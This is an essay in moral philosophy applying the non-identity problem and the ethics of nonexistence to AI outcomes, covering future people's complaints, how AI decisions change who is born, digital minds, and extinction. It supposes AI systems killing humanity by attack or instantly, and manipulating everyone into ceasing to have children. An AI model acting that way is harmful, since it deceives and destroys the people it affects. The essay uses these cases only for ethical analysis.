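# Future People's Complaints About AI Outcomes: The Non-Identity Problem and the Problem of Nonexistence

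## What a complaint is and which people can have one

The non-identity problem is a difficulty in moral philosophy about acts that affect who will exist. Many theories of right and wrong hold that a wrong act always has a victim, someone who can object to what the act did to her. This fits theft, assault and broken promises, but it fits badly when an act reaches far into the future, because the act that leaves later people badly off is often also the reason those particular people exist. If their lives are good on balance, they have a hard time objecting to the act, since without it they would never have existed. Derek Parfit (1984) named the problem and devoted a chapter to it in *Reasons and Persons*. A related difficulty is that people who never exist cannot object to anything, including whatever prevented them from existing.

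Decisions about advanced AI raise both difficulties. Suppose an AI system that nobody can control kills everyone, and human history stops. Or suppose humanity carries on, but decisions about AI change so much about where people live and when they have children that the next century's population consists of different individuals from the ones who would otherwise have lived, and these individuals fare worse than the others would have. Or suppose a government or a company uses AI to hold an oppressive order in place for so long that later generations cannot undo it, a condition that writers on the subject call lock-in. Most people would call each of these a disaster. A theory that demands a victim can condemn the oppressive order most easily, since people suffer under it. After extinction nobody remains to suffer anything, and in the changed future the people who fare badly would not exist had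 the decisions gone otherwise. (Many subjects of a long-lasting tyranny are in that position too, which complicates the easy verdict.)

### The test for a complaint

A complaint is a particular person's objection to an act, based on what the act does to that person. According to Emma Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a person has a complaint against a choice if another option available at the time would have left her with greater well-being. The strength of the complaint depends on how much the choice affects her well-being. Suppose one policy leaves a woman at a well-being level of 30 and another would leave her at 50. She has a complaint against the first, and on the simplest measure its size is 20. If no available policy would lift her above 30, she has no complaint, however poor a life at 30 may be, because the test measures only how far she falls short of the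 alternatives.

Curran takes the idea of a complaint from contractualism, the theory T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this theory, an act is right if it is allowed by principles that no one could reasonably reject. A person may reject a principle only because of what it does to her, so she cannot object that it lowers total happiness. Different people's objections also cannot be added together. In Curran's example of a choice between sparing a hundred people a headache and saving one person from death, the one person's complaint is stronger because the hundred cannot combine theirs. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle when every alternative would burden someone else more heavily.

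Scanlon's personal reasons cover more than welfare, so Curran's test is a simplification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* compares a principle that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. A person burdened under the racist principle may be no worse off than someone would be if burdened under the random one, but she can still reject the racist principle because it fails to respect her. So a contractualist has some room to say that an act wronged a person without lowering her welfare.

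Theories of rights can also allow a person to have a complaint about an act that did not make them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* recounts a case that James Woodward discussed in 1986. A ticket agent refuses to sell Smith an airline seat because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it still violated his right against discrimination.

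The remaining family of person-based theories, person-affecting views, considers only welfare. Elliott Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* defines them as holding that, when all else is equal, people may create someone who would have a good life but do not have to. These views usually rest on the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone. Jan Narveson summed up the view in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Total utilitarianism, by contrast, adds up welfare regardless of whose it is.

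### Ruth, Sarah and Clare

Thornley writes options in a notation that makes these disputes easier to follow. A number after a name gives that person's lifetime welfare. Above zero, the life is good for the person who lives it, or worth living, and below zero it is bad. A blank, printed as "—", means that the person does not exist. In the case he calls Just Bobby, one option is "Bobby 100" and the other is "—". A blank differs from a zero because someone who never exists has no welfare level, while someone whose life contains good and bad that cancel out has a level of zero.

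Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, an essay he sent to a journal the day before he died, compares three imagined women. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she takes a painless treatment her child will die of a disease at forty. With the treatment the same child will live to eighty. Sarah is deciding whether to have a child at all, and any child of hers would have this disease. It does no harm before it kills, so the child's life would probably be well worth living. Clare can conceive now and have a child who will die at forty, or wait two months and have a different child who will live to eighty. Counting one point of welfare for each year of life, as a simplification, the choices look like this:

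| | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | No treatment: child 40 | Treatment: same child 80 |
| Sarah | Conceive: child 40 | No child: — |
| Clare | Conceive now: first child 40, second child — | Wait: first child —, second child 80 |

If Ruth refuses the treatment, her child has a complaint of 40. Sarah's child has a welfare of 40 under one option and does not exist under the other, so the child could not have had a higher welfare, and most people would agree that Sarah does nothing wrong. Clare's first child is in the same position as Sarah's child, yet most people think that Clare ought to wait.

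"It would have been better for Clare's child if she had waited" is true if "Clare's child" means whichever child she has, but it is false of any particular person. Parfit adds that Clare treats her child no differently from the way Sarah treats hers, so if Sarah violates no right and does her child no harm, neither does Clare. If Clare acts wrongly, it is because she could easily have had a different child, but if she does not wait, that child will never exist and so cannot complain.

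The three women illustrate a classification that Parfit first drew up in *Reasons and Persons*. In a same-people choice, such as Ruth's, exactly the same people would exist in both outcomes. Otherwise, the choice is a same-number choice if the same number of people would exist in both outcomes, and a different-number choice if not. Clare faces a same-number choice, since she has one child either way. Sarah faces a different-number choice, which Parfit thinks is the hardest kind. The later essay also separates same-number cases in which some people exist in both outcomes from those in which nobody does.

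AI outcomes can involve any of these kinds of choice. A choice between extinction and survival is a different-number choice. A choice between futures with different people is a same-number choice if the totals happen to match. Parfit thought that effects on numbers could usually be ignored because nobody can predict whether an act will raise or lower them, but that reason doesn't apply when one of the possible numbers is zero. Imposing an oppressive order is a same-people choice for its first subjects, who are already alive, but stops being one as later generations replace them.

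### Who can claim what

People alive now have complaints in the ordinary sense. If someone would have a wellbeing level of 70 in a world where AI goes well and 30 in a world where it kills her early, she has a complaint of 40 against whatever brought about the second world. The non-identity problem doesn't apply to her because she exists in both worlds.

Some people do not exist yet but will exist whatever anyone now decides. Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where a hundred years later it wounds a child. If the child would have existed anyway, and would have been unhurt without the glass, leaving it there harms her as straightforwardly as it would harm a child today. Parfit also rejects the economists' practice of giving later harms less weight simply because they are later. At a discount rate of five per cent a year, he points out, one death next year counts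 for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. However, the group of people who will exist whatever is decided shrinks over time. A person would never have existed if her parents had not conceived her within about a month of when they did, so as the decades pass, a decision that affects many people's lives leaves fewer and fewer people who would have existed either way.

Other people will exist only if the choice goes one way. Their claims depend on how their lives go and on what else was possible. Curran sets these people aside by assuming that future people have the same sort of complaints as present people and that the size of the population is fixed. Without those assumptions, a person with a life worth living has no complaint under her test if she would not have existed under any alternative. Thornley describes a choice between creating Amy with welfare 1 and creating Bobby with welfare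 100, in which Amy, if created, has no complaint. He then adds the option of creating both with welfare 10. If Amy is created with welfare 1, she could now have had 10, so by Curran's test she has a complaint of 9. The subjects of a locked-in order may be in Amy's second situation. The order's founders determined who would exist, but later rulers who could relieve their subjects are dealing with people who already exist.

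Scanlon gives no claim to people who never exist. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) report in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick have joined him in arguing that nobody can have an interest in being brought into existence. Whether a possible person has claims can therefore depend on the very choice being judged. If Clare conceives now, her first child will be a person with interests she must respect, but if she waits, that child will never exist and will have no claims.

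### Whether existing can be better than never existing

Philosophers dispute whether a life can be better or worse for a person than no life, and many say it cannot. John Broome gives the standard argument. If it were better for Bobby to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for him. But if he had never lived, there would have been no Bobby for it to be worse for, so it is not better for him to live. Narveson had earlier made the same point, arguing that a child is not happier as a result of being born, because the child was not in some less happy condition beforehand. *The Worseness of Nonexistence* describes the underlying thought, that one state can be better for a person than another only if the person exists in both.

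Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2012), in *Better to be than not to be?*, observe that this argument works equally well against the claim that a life of torment is worse for someone than never existing. They imagine a choice between a future whose people have excellent lives (at welfare level 100, say) and a future in which entirely different people have hellish lives (at −100). Everyone alive now fares the same either way. If existing cannot be better or worse for anyone than not existing, and if one outcome can be better than another only by being better for someone, then the first future is not better than the second, a conclusion hardly anyone can believe.

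Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think Broome's second step is the mistake. "Better for" relates three things: two states of affairs and a person. The states can be compared whether or not they come about, but the person has to exist. Bobby exists, so living can be better for him than never living. Had he not existed, the comparison would have lacked one of its three terms and would not have held, so nothing absurd follows. In *Comparing existence and non-existence* (2021), Greaves and Cusbert reject a related metaphysical argument because it would imply that no world is better than any other for any person. *Glad to be alive* (2023) also defends comparisons between a person's existence and her never having existed.

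The replies are good, but they don't give a complaint to people who never exist. Even on Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's account, the comparison holds only if the person exists, so Bobby has no complaint if he is never created. The replies don't give Clare's first child a complaint either, because they imply that existing is better for that child than never existing. They matter most for people whose lifetime wellbeing is below zero.

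### Miserable lives and missing complainants

The procreation asymmetry is the claim that, other things equal, people must not create someone who would have a miserable life but need not create someone who would have a happy one. In the notation, choosing "Sam −50" over "—" is wrong, and choosing "—" over "Bobby 100" is permissible. Complaints seem to explain this neatly, because Sam could object to being created, whereas if Bobby is never created, he does not exist to object.

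The first half of the explanation does not follow from Curran's test alone, because a blank is not a higher level than −50. One addition that could fill the gap is what Jacob Nebel, in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, calls asymmetric comparativism, the view that a miserable life is worse for a person than not existing but a happy life is not better. Nebel tries to show how this could be true by building on a similar asymmetry about the value of early death. Another option is to drop the comparison. Parfit says that fifty years of suffering would be bad for Sam in itself, as pain is, whatever the alternative, and that would give Sam his objection. But Parfit thinks that if a bad life can be bad for someone although its absence would not have been better for him, a good life can be good for someone in the same way, and creating him benefits him. This leads to the wide principles, which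 compare how much different possible people would benefit. On Parfit's view, the reasons against harming are at most stronger than the reasons for benefiting.

Parfit also names two strong claims that many defenders of victim-based morality accept. The Narrow Telic Principle is that one outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one. The Narrow Deontic Principle is that an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. In his opening example, a discovery would let everyone alive live for a thousand years but leave them unable to have children. Everyone uses it, and human history ends when they die. This is worse for no one, so the two principles imply that the outcome is no worse and that no one acted wrongly. They imply the same about Clare's choice. David Boonin accepts the deontic principle but rejects the telic one, so he can say that a woman in Clare's position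 makes things go much worse but does nothing wrong. Parfit rejects both principles.

On a more permissive view, which Parfit calls the No Complainants Claim, an act can be wrong only if it wrongs somebody who exists or will exist. This allows that Smith can be wronged in the airline ticket case, and that the dead can be wronged, since an act may wrong people without being worse for them. It still implies that merely failing to create happy people is not wrong. Parfit grants that the claim has psychological and moral force, and he connects it with a narrow reading of Scanlon on which nobody can owe anything to people who never exist. But Scanlon himself says that what people owe to each other is only part of morality, so an act that gives no one a complaint may still be wrong in some other way. Parfit also argues, on the other side, that people who come to exist and have good lives have reason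 to be grateful for it. Someone who wanted only to avoid giving grounds for complaint could succeed by doing nothing, but giving people reason for gratitude requires doing them some good.

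## How decisions about AI change who is born

In Parfit's example, Clare knowingly changes which child she will have by waiting two months. Most people who make decisions about AI won't be thinking about who will be born. But if a government halts AI development for ten years, or a company puts a powerful system into most of the world's offices within a year, couples will meet, marry and conceive at different times than they otherwise would have. Many philosophers conclude that almost everyone born a few generations later would owe their existence to the decision. This conclusion depends on a claim about conception that is hard to dispute and a much less certain claim about how fast small disturbances spread.

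### Why a month makes a different person

Parfit (1984) begins *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, with the Time-Dependence Claim. Its first version holds that if your parents had not conceived you when they did, you would in fact never have existed. Everyone grows from one egg and one sperm. If your parents had conceived a few days earlier or later, the egg would have been the same, but Parfit argues that even a few seconds' difference would almost certainly have meant a different sperm. The child would then have had some of your genes but not others, and people disagree about whether that child would have been you. Parfit avoids this disagreement by relying on a weaker version, which holds that you would never have existed if your parents had not conceived within a month of when they did, because the egg would then have been different too.

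Rough figures suggest that a couple whose timing changed would very rarely have the same child by luck. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, put the number of sperm in a typical ejaculation at 200 million, though they are philosophers and cite no medical source. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives UN figures for July 2026 that include 642 million children under five, or about 128 million for each year of age. If a disturbance meant that the sperm was drawn afresh for each of these children, and every sperm was equally likely to succeed, fewer than one child a year worldwide would be the same. Even with only 20 million sperm, the number would be about six. Sperm are not in fact equally likely to succeed, so the odds may be better, but even odds a thousand times better than one in 200 million would give about 640 children out of 128 million.

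So for any couple whose timing does change, the claim is about as secure as claims of this kind get. It is harder to know how many couples' timing a decision changes, and how soon.

### From a changed schedule to a changed population

A policy can change when people conceive even if it has nothing to do with families. During the British miners' strike of 1974, television closed down an hour early, and Parfit says in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* that this affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. He offers no data, but the claim is plausible. A larger policy changes the details of people's lives for years. Some people marry someone else, and those who marry the same person conceive at different times. Their children go to school, take jobs, fall in love and affect other people's lives, which changes the timing of further conceptions among people the policy never directly affected.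 Parfit compares the spread to ripples in a pool, except that these ripples grow. He asks how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

Parfit thought it plausible that, one or two centuries after a community chose between two economic policies, nobody living there would have been born under the other policy. He didn't calculate this, but MacAskill and Mogensen offer a calculation for the much smaller act of driving to a supermarket. The driver slightly speeds up or slows down many other journeys, and some of the people making them were going to conceive a child that day. Assuming that the average person produces one child in a lifetime, they estimate in a footnote that an act has probably altered a conception once it has affected 700,000 days of people's lives.

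The figure of 700,000 days looks far too high, since it is more than 1,900 years, far longer than anyone lives. MacAskill gave 70,000 days in an interview a few months later, and Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, give 7,500 in their introduction to the same interview, based on a life of 30,000 days and two children per person. On the UN figures, the world's 8.3 billion people together live through about 3 trillion days each year, and about 128 million children are born. Since each child has two parents, a person conceives a child on about one in every 11,800 of those days. An act that alters the day of 12,000 people picked at random will therefore, on average, affect one of them on a day when they conceive a child. The published threshold of 700,000 is too cautious by a factor of about sixty, and correcting it strengthens the argument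 it supports.

Even 12,000 may be too many. MacAskill and Mogensen add that a slight change to one day changes the days after it, and if an act alters the rest of a person's life in this way, it changes when that person conceives each later child.

There is less support for estimates of how long these effects take to reach everyone. Wiblin and Harris write that basically everybody alive would be a different person "after 100 or maybe 200 years" because somebody went to the cinema. MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take "hundreds or thousands of years" before everyone whom an act affects also owes their existence to it. Neither source includes the reasoning behind its estimate, and the estimates served different purposes. MacAskill and Mogensen need the process to be slow because they argue that a drive to the shops will harm large numbers of people who would have existed anyway.

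A rough model shows how a gap like this can arise. Suppose that an act alters one conception, and that the new person changes the schedules of ten people a day from birth onwards. She then disturbs 3,650 person-days a year, enough to alter one further conception about every three years. If everyone born from an altered conception does the same, their number grows by about 31 per cent a year, and after a little over seventy years they are altering every conception in the world. If each of them disturbs only one person a day, the process takes several centuries, even allowing for their own children. Nobody knows which number is closer, and the answer depends on how small a disturbance can be and still count. The model also assumes that people mix evenly across the world, but an isolated village might take much longer to reach.

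### What AI changes, and how large a decision has to be

AI can affect who is conceived through most parts of daily life. It can change how long people work and which jobs exist in which cities, and therefore who moves, who commutes and who sits next to whom. Software that recommends people, events or films affects whom people meet and how they spend an evening. Talking to a chatbot at midnight takes time that would have gone to sleep or to a partner. A couple may put off having a child after losing a job to automation, or have one sooner if their income rises.

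The claim that decisions about AI change who is born does not depend on whether they raise or lower the number of births, which is a separate and harder question. If an office lets its staff go home twenty minutes earlier because software has finished the reports, that will change which children they have, even if they have exactly as many as before. An effect of AI on total numbers would also be hard to detect because population forecasts are poor. The United Nations (2024) expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. According to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, a recent paper by Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick puts the peak at about 9 billion, around 2056.

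A person conceives a child on about one day in 11,800. If a hundred million people started using an AI system that changed their day a little, about 8,500 of them would conceive a child on the first day. Over a year, the system would alter the timing of practically every conception among its users, about three million in all. An engineer at an AI company who stays late to run one more test might slightly delay a thousand other motorists on the drive home. The chance that one of them conceives that day is about 8 per cent, and if none does, the delays may still affect conceptions on later days.

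*The Identity Horizon* (2026), a blog post that proposes to measure how quickly a choice replaces one set of living people with another, distinguishes serial from parallel spread, though it doesn't establish any speeds. A choice of partner spreads serially, outward from a few family lines, while a war or a pandemic spreads in parallel, disturbing many lines at once. The engineer's late evening would spread serially. A long, enforced pause in AI development or a rapid deployment would spread in parallel, because either would change the jobs, investments and products that large numbers of people would otherwise have had. A pause may take time to reach most people, however. If the systems it holds back would not have been in wide use for another five years, then for those five years it would affect conceptions mainly through the people who build and finance AI, and through anyone who changed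 their plans on hearing the news.

Parfit distinguished small choices from large ones more sharply. He imagined a technician who lazily fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands of people. He contrasted this with a community that chooses a risky energy policy, which leads to a similar catastrophe after two centuries. He assumed that the technician's choice would not affect who was born in that time, whereas the community's choice would change everyone. If MacAskill and Mogensen are right about trips to the supermarket, the assumption about the technician is doubtful, since checking the tank would have delayed whatever he did next. Parfit can still stipulate it, and over shorter periods it may be close to the truth. In the faster version of the rough model above, one altered conception leads to only a few thousand altered people after thirty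 years. So if an engineer skips a safety test and a disaster results thirty years later, nearly all of the victims would have existed had she run the test, and they can complain about the lapse in the ordinary way. If the same disaster came thirty years after a worldwide deployment, many of the younger victims would not have existed without the deployment, so they could not complain about the decision to deploy in that way.

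### Counting the people conceived before and after

However fast the effects spread, a decision cannot change the identity of anyone whose parents have already conceived them. This puts a ceiling on how many living people could owe their existence to a decision at any given time, and the UN age figures show where the ceiling is. The simplest method is to look back from July 2026. Someone conceived after July 2016 was born after about April 2017, so was at most nine and a quarter years old in July 2026. Counting everyone below that age, and below the matching ages for decisions thirty and sixty years back, gives the following (it assumes that birthdays fall evenly within each five-year age group):

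| Date of the decision | Living in July 2026, conceived after it | Living in July 2026, already conceived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2016 (10 years before) | 1.21 billion (15%) | 7.09 billion (85%) |
| July 1996 (30 years before) | 3.81 billion (46%) | 4.49 billion (54%) |
| July 1966 (60 years before) | 6.98 billion (84%) | 1.32 billion (16%) |

For a decision taken in 2026 the shares will rise more slowly, because birth rates have fallen and the population is getting older. At thirty years, suppose that births continue at today's rate and that the population in 2056 is the 9 billion that Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect. Then about 42 per cent of living people would have been conceived after the decision, and since their forecast has births falling, the true share on their figures would be lower. For sixty years a rough floor is available. Even if all 3.9 billion people now under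 thirty were still alive in 2086, they would make up only 38 per cent of the UN's projected 10.3 billion, so around 62 per cent or more would be people conceived after 2026. (Some people now over thirty will live past ninety, but far more of those under thirty will die before 2086.)

Everyone in the right-hand column of the table still has an ordinary complaint if the decision makes their life worse. This group includes children who were in the womb when the decision was made and, arguably, people who were then frozen embryos, since the egg and sperm had already joined. But the decision can still affect whether a frozen embryo is implanted.

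Some people conceived after the decision would have been born anyway, and their number depends on how quickly the decision affects conceptions. Suppose a worldwide deployment affects conceptions so quickly that the unaffected share halves every year. At today's birth rate, about 185 million later-born people, added up over all future years, would then have existed either way. If the share halves every ten years, the total is about 1.85 billion. Of all the children born in the first thirty years, about 5 per cent would have existed anyway in the fast case and about 42 per cent in the slow one. Both halving times are invented, and nobody seems to have estimated the real one for AI or any other technology.

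An act that changes who is born can also give people who would have existed anyway grounds for complaint. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that someone who exists only because of your drive to the shops may one day cause a fatal crash, and the victim may be someone who would have existed even if you had stayed home. That person is worse off because you drove, while others are better off because the driver who would have killed them was never born. This is how MacAskill and Mogensen answer the objection that few people can be harmed by an identity-affecting act. AI decisions likewise affect people already conceived both directly and by changing which younger people they will live alongside. But nobody can predict who will gain or lose from that change, so it is hard to see how it would count for or against any particular AI policy.

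### Other accounts of who someone is

The Time-Dependence Claim is about what would in fact have happened, so philosophers can accept it while disagreeing about what could have happened. On what Parfit calls the Origin View, nobody could have grown from a different pair of cells. On the main rival view, a person could have had different parents, provided that some other child had been sufficiently like them or had lived a sufficiently similar life. In Parfit's example, if Plato's parents had been childless and another Greek couple had had a son who wrote *The Republic*, that son would have been Plato. People who hold this view can still accept the Time-Dependence Claim, because they would agree that if your parents had conceived a month later, nobody sufficiently like you would in fact have been born. Decisions about AI make such a match even less likely, since a life in a world that AI has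 transformed would seldom closely resemble a life in a world that it has not.

Clark Wolf disagrees with the whole approach. In *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?* (2009), he argues that the standards for saying that someone in one possible world is the same person as someone in another are too vague to support fine judgements about which egg met which sperm. He prefers a coarser account, on which the same child could have been born with a genetic impairment or in perfect health. In one of his examples, a drunken physician misplaces the test results of a man called Alph, who as a result conceives a child in a year when any child of his will have a severe defect. On the usual account, his daughter Beth cannot say that she would have been better off without the physician's mistake, because a healthy child conceived in another year would have been someone else,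 but on Wolf's account she can. Wolf reports that American courts have refused compensation to children in positions like Beth's on the ground that they would not otherwise have existed.

If Wolf is right, a decision about AI would change the identities of far fewer people in the first few decades, because most couples would still be together and their first child in one future could be the same person as their first child in the other. It isn't clear how well this works for later generations. Once the decision has changed who marries whom, the two futures no longer share couples whose first children could be matched, and a few generations later none of the parents would be the same people either. One could match people by something looser, such as their place in society, but then "the same person" would mean something like "whoever fills that position". Parfit found the same ambiguity in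 the phrase "Clare's child". So a coarser account of identity would probably slow the change in who is born but not prevent it, and it helps least with outcomes a century or more away.

### Minds that do not begin with conception

The points above concern people who begin as an egg and a sperm. Some AI systems may turn out to be minds whose lives can go well or badly for them, though this is disputed. If so, their existence would not depend on which sperm fertilized which egg. A trained AI model is a file of numbers. Suppose a company trains one and stores the file in 2030, and in 2031 governments choose between a ten-year pause in AI development and no pause. Either way, someone could first run the model in 2042. If a digital mind's starting state determines its identity, much as a particular egg and sperm determine a person's identity on the Origin View, the same mind would exist in both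 futures. Say its welfare would be 80 with a pause and 30 without one. It would then have a complaint of 50 against the decision not to pause, even though it first ran eleven years later, whereas a human born in 2042 might well have no complaint.

A decision about AI can also affect which models are trained later. Training usually starts from random numbers, and the result also depends on which data the developers use and in what order. A developer who begins a month later, with newer data and new random numbers, will get a different model file. Unlike parents, developers can record the random numbers and the data and repeat the run, so the same mind could in principle begin in two quite different futures. But a ten-year pause would change the data, the hardware and the engineers, so most of the models trained after it would probably not have existed without it, as is true of most of the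 children born after it.

Copying digital minds raises a problem that rarely arises with humans. Suppose a stored file runs as 1,000 copies in one future and 10 in the other. If all the copies are one mind, that mind exists in both futures, and the only problem is how to add up its welfare. If each running copy is a separate mind, then presumably 10 of the 1,000 would have existed either way and 990 would not, but all of them started from the same state, and nothing about the file determines which 10. The Origin View faces a small version of this problem with identical twins, who grow from one pair of cells but are two people. Parfit set twins aside because his argument didn't need them. With digital minds, the number of complaints against a decision could depend on whether the copies count as one mind or many.

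## Who can complain if AI causes human extinction

If an AI system killed everyone on Earth, most of its victims would have very strong complaints of the ordinary kind, because they would otherwise have gone on living. A victim conceived after the decision to build the system may owe her existence to that decision, but she can still object to the killing itself and to every later failure to prevent it. Extinction would therefore wrong its victims, but a theory based on complaints leaves out the loss of everyone who would have been born afterwards.

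The philosopher Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process or event by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. Someone may fear a painful death without minding that she will no longer exist, or she may mind both. Torres applies the distinction to extinction caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. Torres is sceptical of the arguments that such a system would kill everyone, and uses the examples only to separate the ethical questions.

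### Three ways an AI system might end humanity

In one of Torres's examples, the system attacks people with lethal drones or engineered pathogens while undermining the financial, agricultural and governmental systems that keep them alive. In another, it kills everyone at the same instant, without pain or warning. In the last, it uses extraordinary powers of persuasion to convince everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over 120 years as the people already born grow old and die. Its argument comes from the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that the absence of pain is good even when nobody is there to enjoy it, but that the absence of pleasure is not bad when nobody is there to miss it. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm.

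To compare the complaints, suppose that everyone would otherwise live to eighty and that each year of life is worth one point. Suppose also that the violent attack lasts a week and that the terror and pain cost each victim 5 points. For the childless ending, suppose that births stop all at once, and that once nobody is under sixty, life becomes so hard that each further year is worth nothing. These figures are invented, but they give a sense of how the complaints differ:

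| Age when the killing happens or births stop | Violent killing | Instant killing | No more children |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newborn | 85 | 80, or 0 if death is no harm | 20 |
| 10 | 75 | 70, or 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 45 | 40, or 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 15 | 10, or 0 | 0 |
| Never conceived | None | None | None |

The violent killing produces the strongest complaints, and the youngest victims lose the most. Torres adds that people find it very hard to grasp so many deaths. The difference between three deaths and four feels much larger than the one between 1,984,723 and 1,984,724, though both are one death. Considering complaints one person at a time at least guards against this error, since the newborn's complaint is 85 however many others die with her.

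The instant killing causes no suffering, so its victims have a complaint only if death harms the person who dies. Epicurus argued that it does not, because death has not come while we exist, and we no longer exist once it has. If he was right, no one can complain about lost years, and the victims of the violent attack have complaints of only 5 points each, for their week of terror. The usual reply is to compare whole lives. A woman killed at forty has a life worth 40 instead of the 80 it would otherwise have been worth, so death makes her life 40 points worse even if she never experiences the loss.

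Someone who gives no complaint to people who never exist need not agree with Epicurus that death is not a harm, even though the dead do not exist either. The woman killed at forty has a lifetime welfare in both outcomes, whereas someone conceived in only one outcome has a lifetime welfare only in that one. Curran's test therefore gives the woman a complaint of 40 and the person who is never conceived none. An Epicurean can also object to the instant killing without claiming that death is a harm. The airline agent who refused Smith a seat violated his right while saving his life, and killing people without their consent presumably violates their rights too.

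### The complaints of the last generation

The childless ending shortens nobody's life, and Torres thinks that people who care only about harm to existing people would presumably accept it if the system used genuinely good arguments and coerced no one. That condition is demanding, and Torres also describes the system as having a "superpower" of "social manipulation". People whom it tricked out of having children could object to the trickery, much as Smith could object to the agent's racism. Some of them would also have been happier as parents, which gives them an ordinary complaint about lost welfare.

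The children already alive when births stop have a different complaint. They did not take part in the decision, and they will be old in a world with no younger people to grow food, staff hospitals or keep them company. In the table, the newborn loses twenty years of worthwhile life and the ten-year-old loses ten. If the AI system runs the farms and hospitals, the loss may be much smaller, although the loneliness would remain. The non-identity problem does not weaken their complaint, because their parents had already conceived them.

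The sudden stop in births matters a good deal in this example. Suppose instead that the system takes forty years to persuade everyone. A campaign on that scale would change when almost everybody conceives, so most children born in its last years would not have existed without it. They would spend the longest time in a shrinking population, but if their lives were still worth living, they would have no complaint against the campaign as a whole. They could complain only about what people did after conceiving them, such as not having younger children who would have kept them company. The people who fare worst would therefore have weaker grounds for objecting to the campaign than people born before it began.

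Knowing that humanity is ending may cause additional suffering. People comfort each other in bad times by saying that it is not the end of the world, and Torres observes that this would not help if it were. Torres calls this the no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis and traces it to the early nineteenth century. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, a pandemic leaves one survivor, who suffers from severe loneliness. More recently, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that many people who knew extinction was near would become despondent and lose their attachment to much of what gives their lives value. The instant killing would cause none of this distress, since nobody would see it coming. The violent killing would cause a week of distress, and the childless ending could cause decades, though presumably less for people who had been sincerely convinced that humanity should end.

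Torres reports that Benatar, who opposes having children, thinks creating some new people might be justified if it spared the final generation a miserable life. Under this proposal, which Benatar calls phased extinction, each generation would be smaller than the one before, so fewer people would face the end. But on his view, anyone created for this purpose is harmed by being created, so she has a complaint too, and she could fairly say that others created her for their own benefit.

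Governments could try to prevent the childless ending by forcing people to have children. Narveson (1983) rejects such coercion. He regards the survival of the species as a shared human interest rather than a moral requirement, so it cannot justify violating individual liberty. On his account, survival depends on people choosing to have children. People forced to become parents would have strong complaints of their own, very possibly stronger than the newborn's complaint of 20.

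### What the end of humanity adds to the deaths

Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it causes suffering or cuts lives short against people's will. Torres calls this the consensus view and sorts theories by what they add to it. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of Going Extinct is bad, and the state of Being Extinct doesn't matter morally. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad. On pro-extinction views, Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most people who hold these views condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

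Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications and some sympathy for the other two positions. Jan Narveson holds a purer version. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), he denied that Bentham and Mill, the founders of utilitarianism, meant that we should seek the greatest total happiness, which seems to imply a duty to produce happy children. According to the paper's abstract, calculations of utility presuppose that the people whose happiness is in question exist, and the procreation asymmetry follows from that. Torres reports that Narveson therefore saw nothing bad in everyone freely choosing to have no children, even if humanity died out.

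Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a related position on which extinction, other things equal, makes things neither better nor worse, and what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. She adds that neutrality about creating happy people needs certain restrictions to be credible.

Parfit took the opposite view in *Reasons and Persons*, where he compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, went further and called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Further-loss theorists need not be utilitarians, since some mourn the loss of science, art or unfinished human projects rather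 than happiness.

Suppose that 8.3 billion people are alive and that each would lose 40 points by dying. A catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of them would cause a total loss of about 329 billion points, and killing the remaining 83 million would add another 3.3 billion. On an equivalence view that adds up losses, the final 1 per cent of deaths is about as bad as any other 1 per cent. It may be less bad if the survivors would have had worse lives after the catastrophe. If living in the ruins would have lost them 25 points each, killing them as well makes each only 15 points worse off, which adds about 1.2 billion.

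On Parfit's view, the loss from the same 83 million deaths also includes everyone who would have descended from the survivors. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people, which assumes a constant population, hundred-year lifetimes and another ten million years of human history. That is about six million future people for each of the last 83 million to die. An equivalence theorist can accept this arithmetic without changing her verdict, because none of those future people would be worse off for never having existed.

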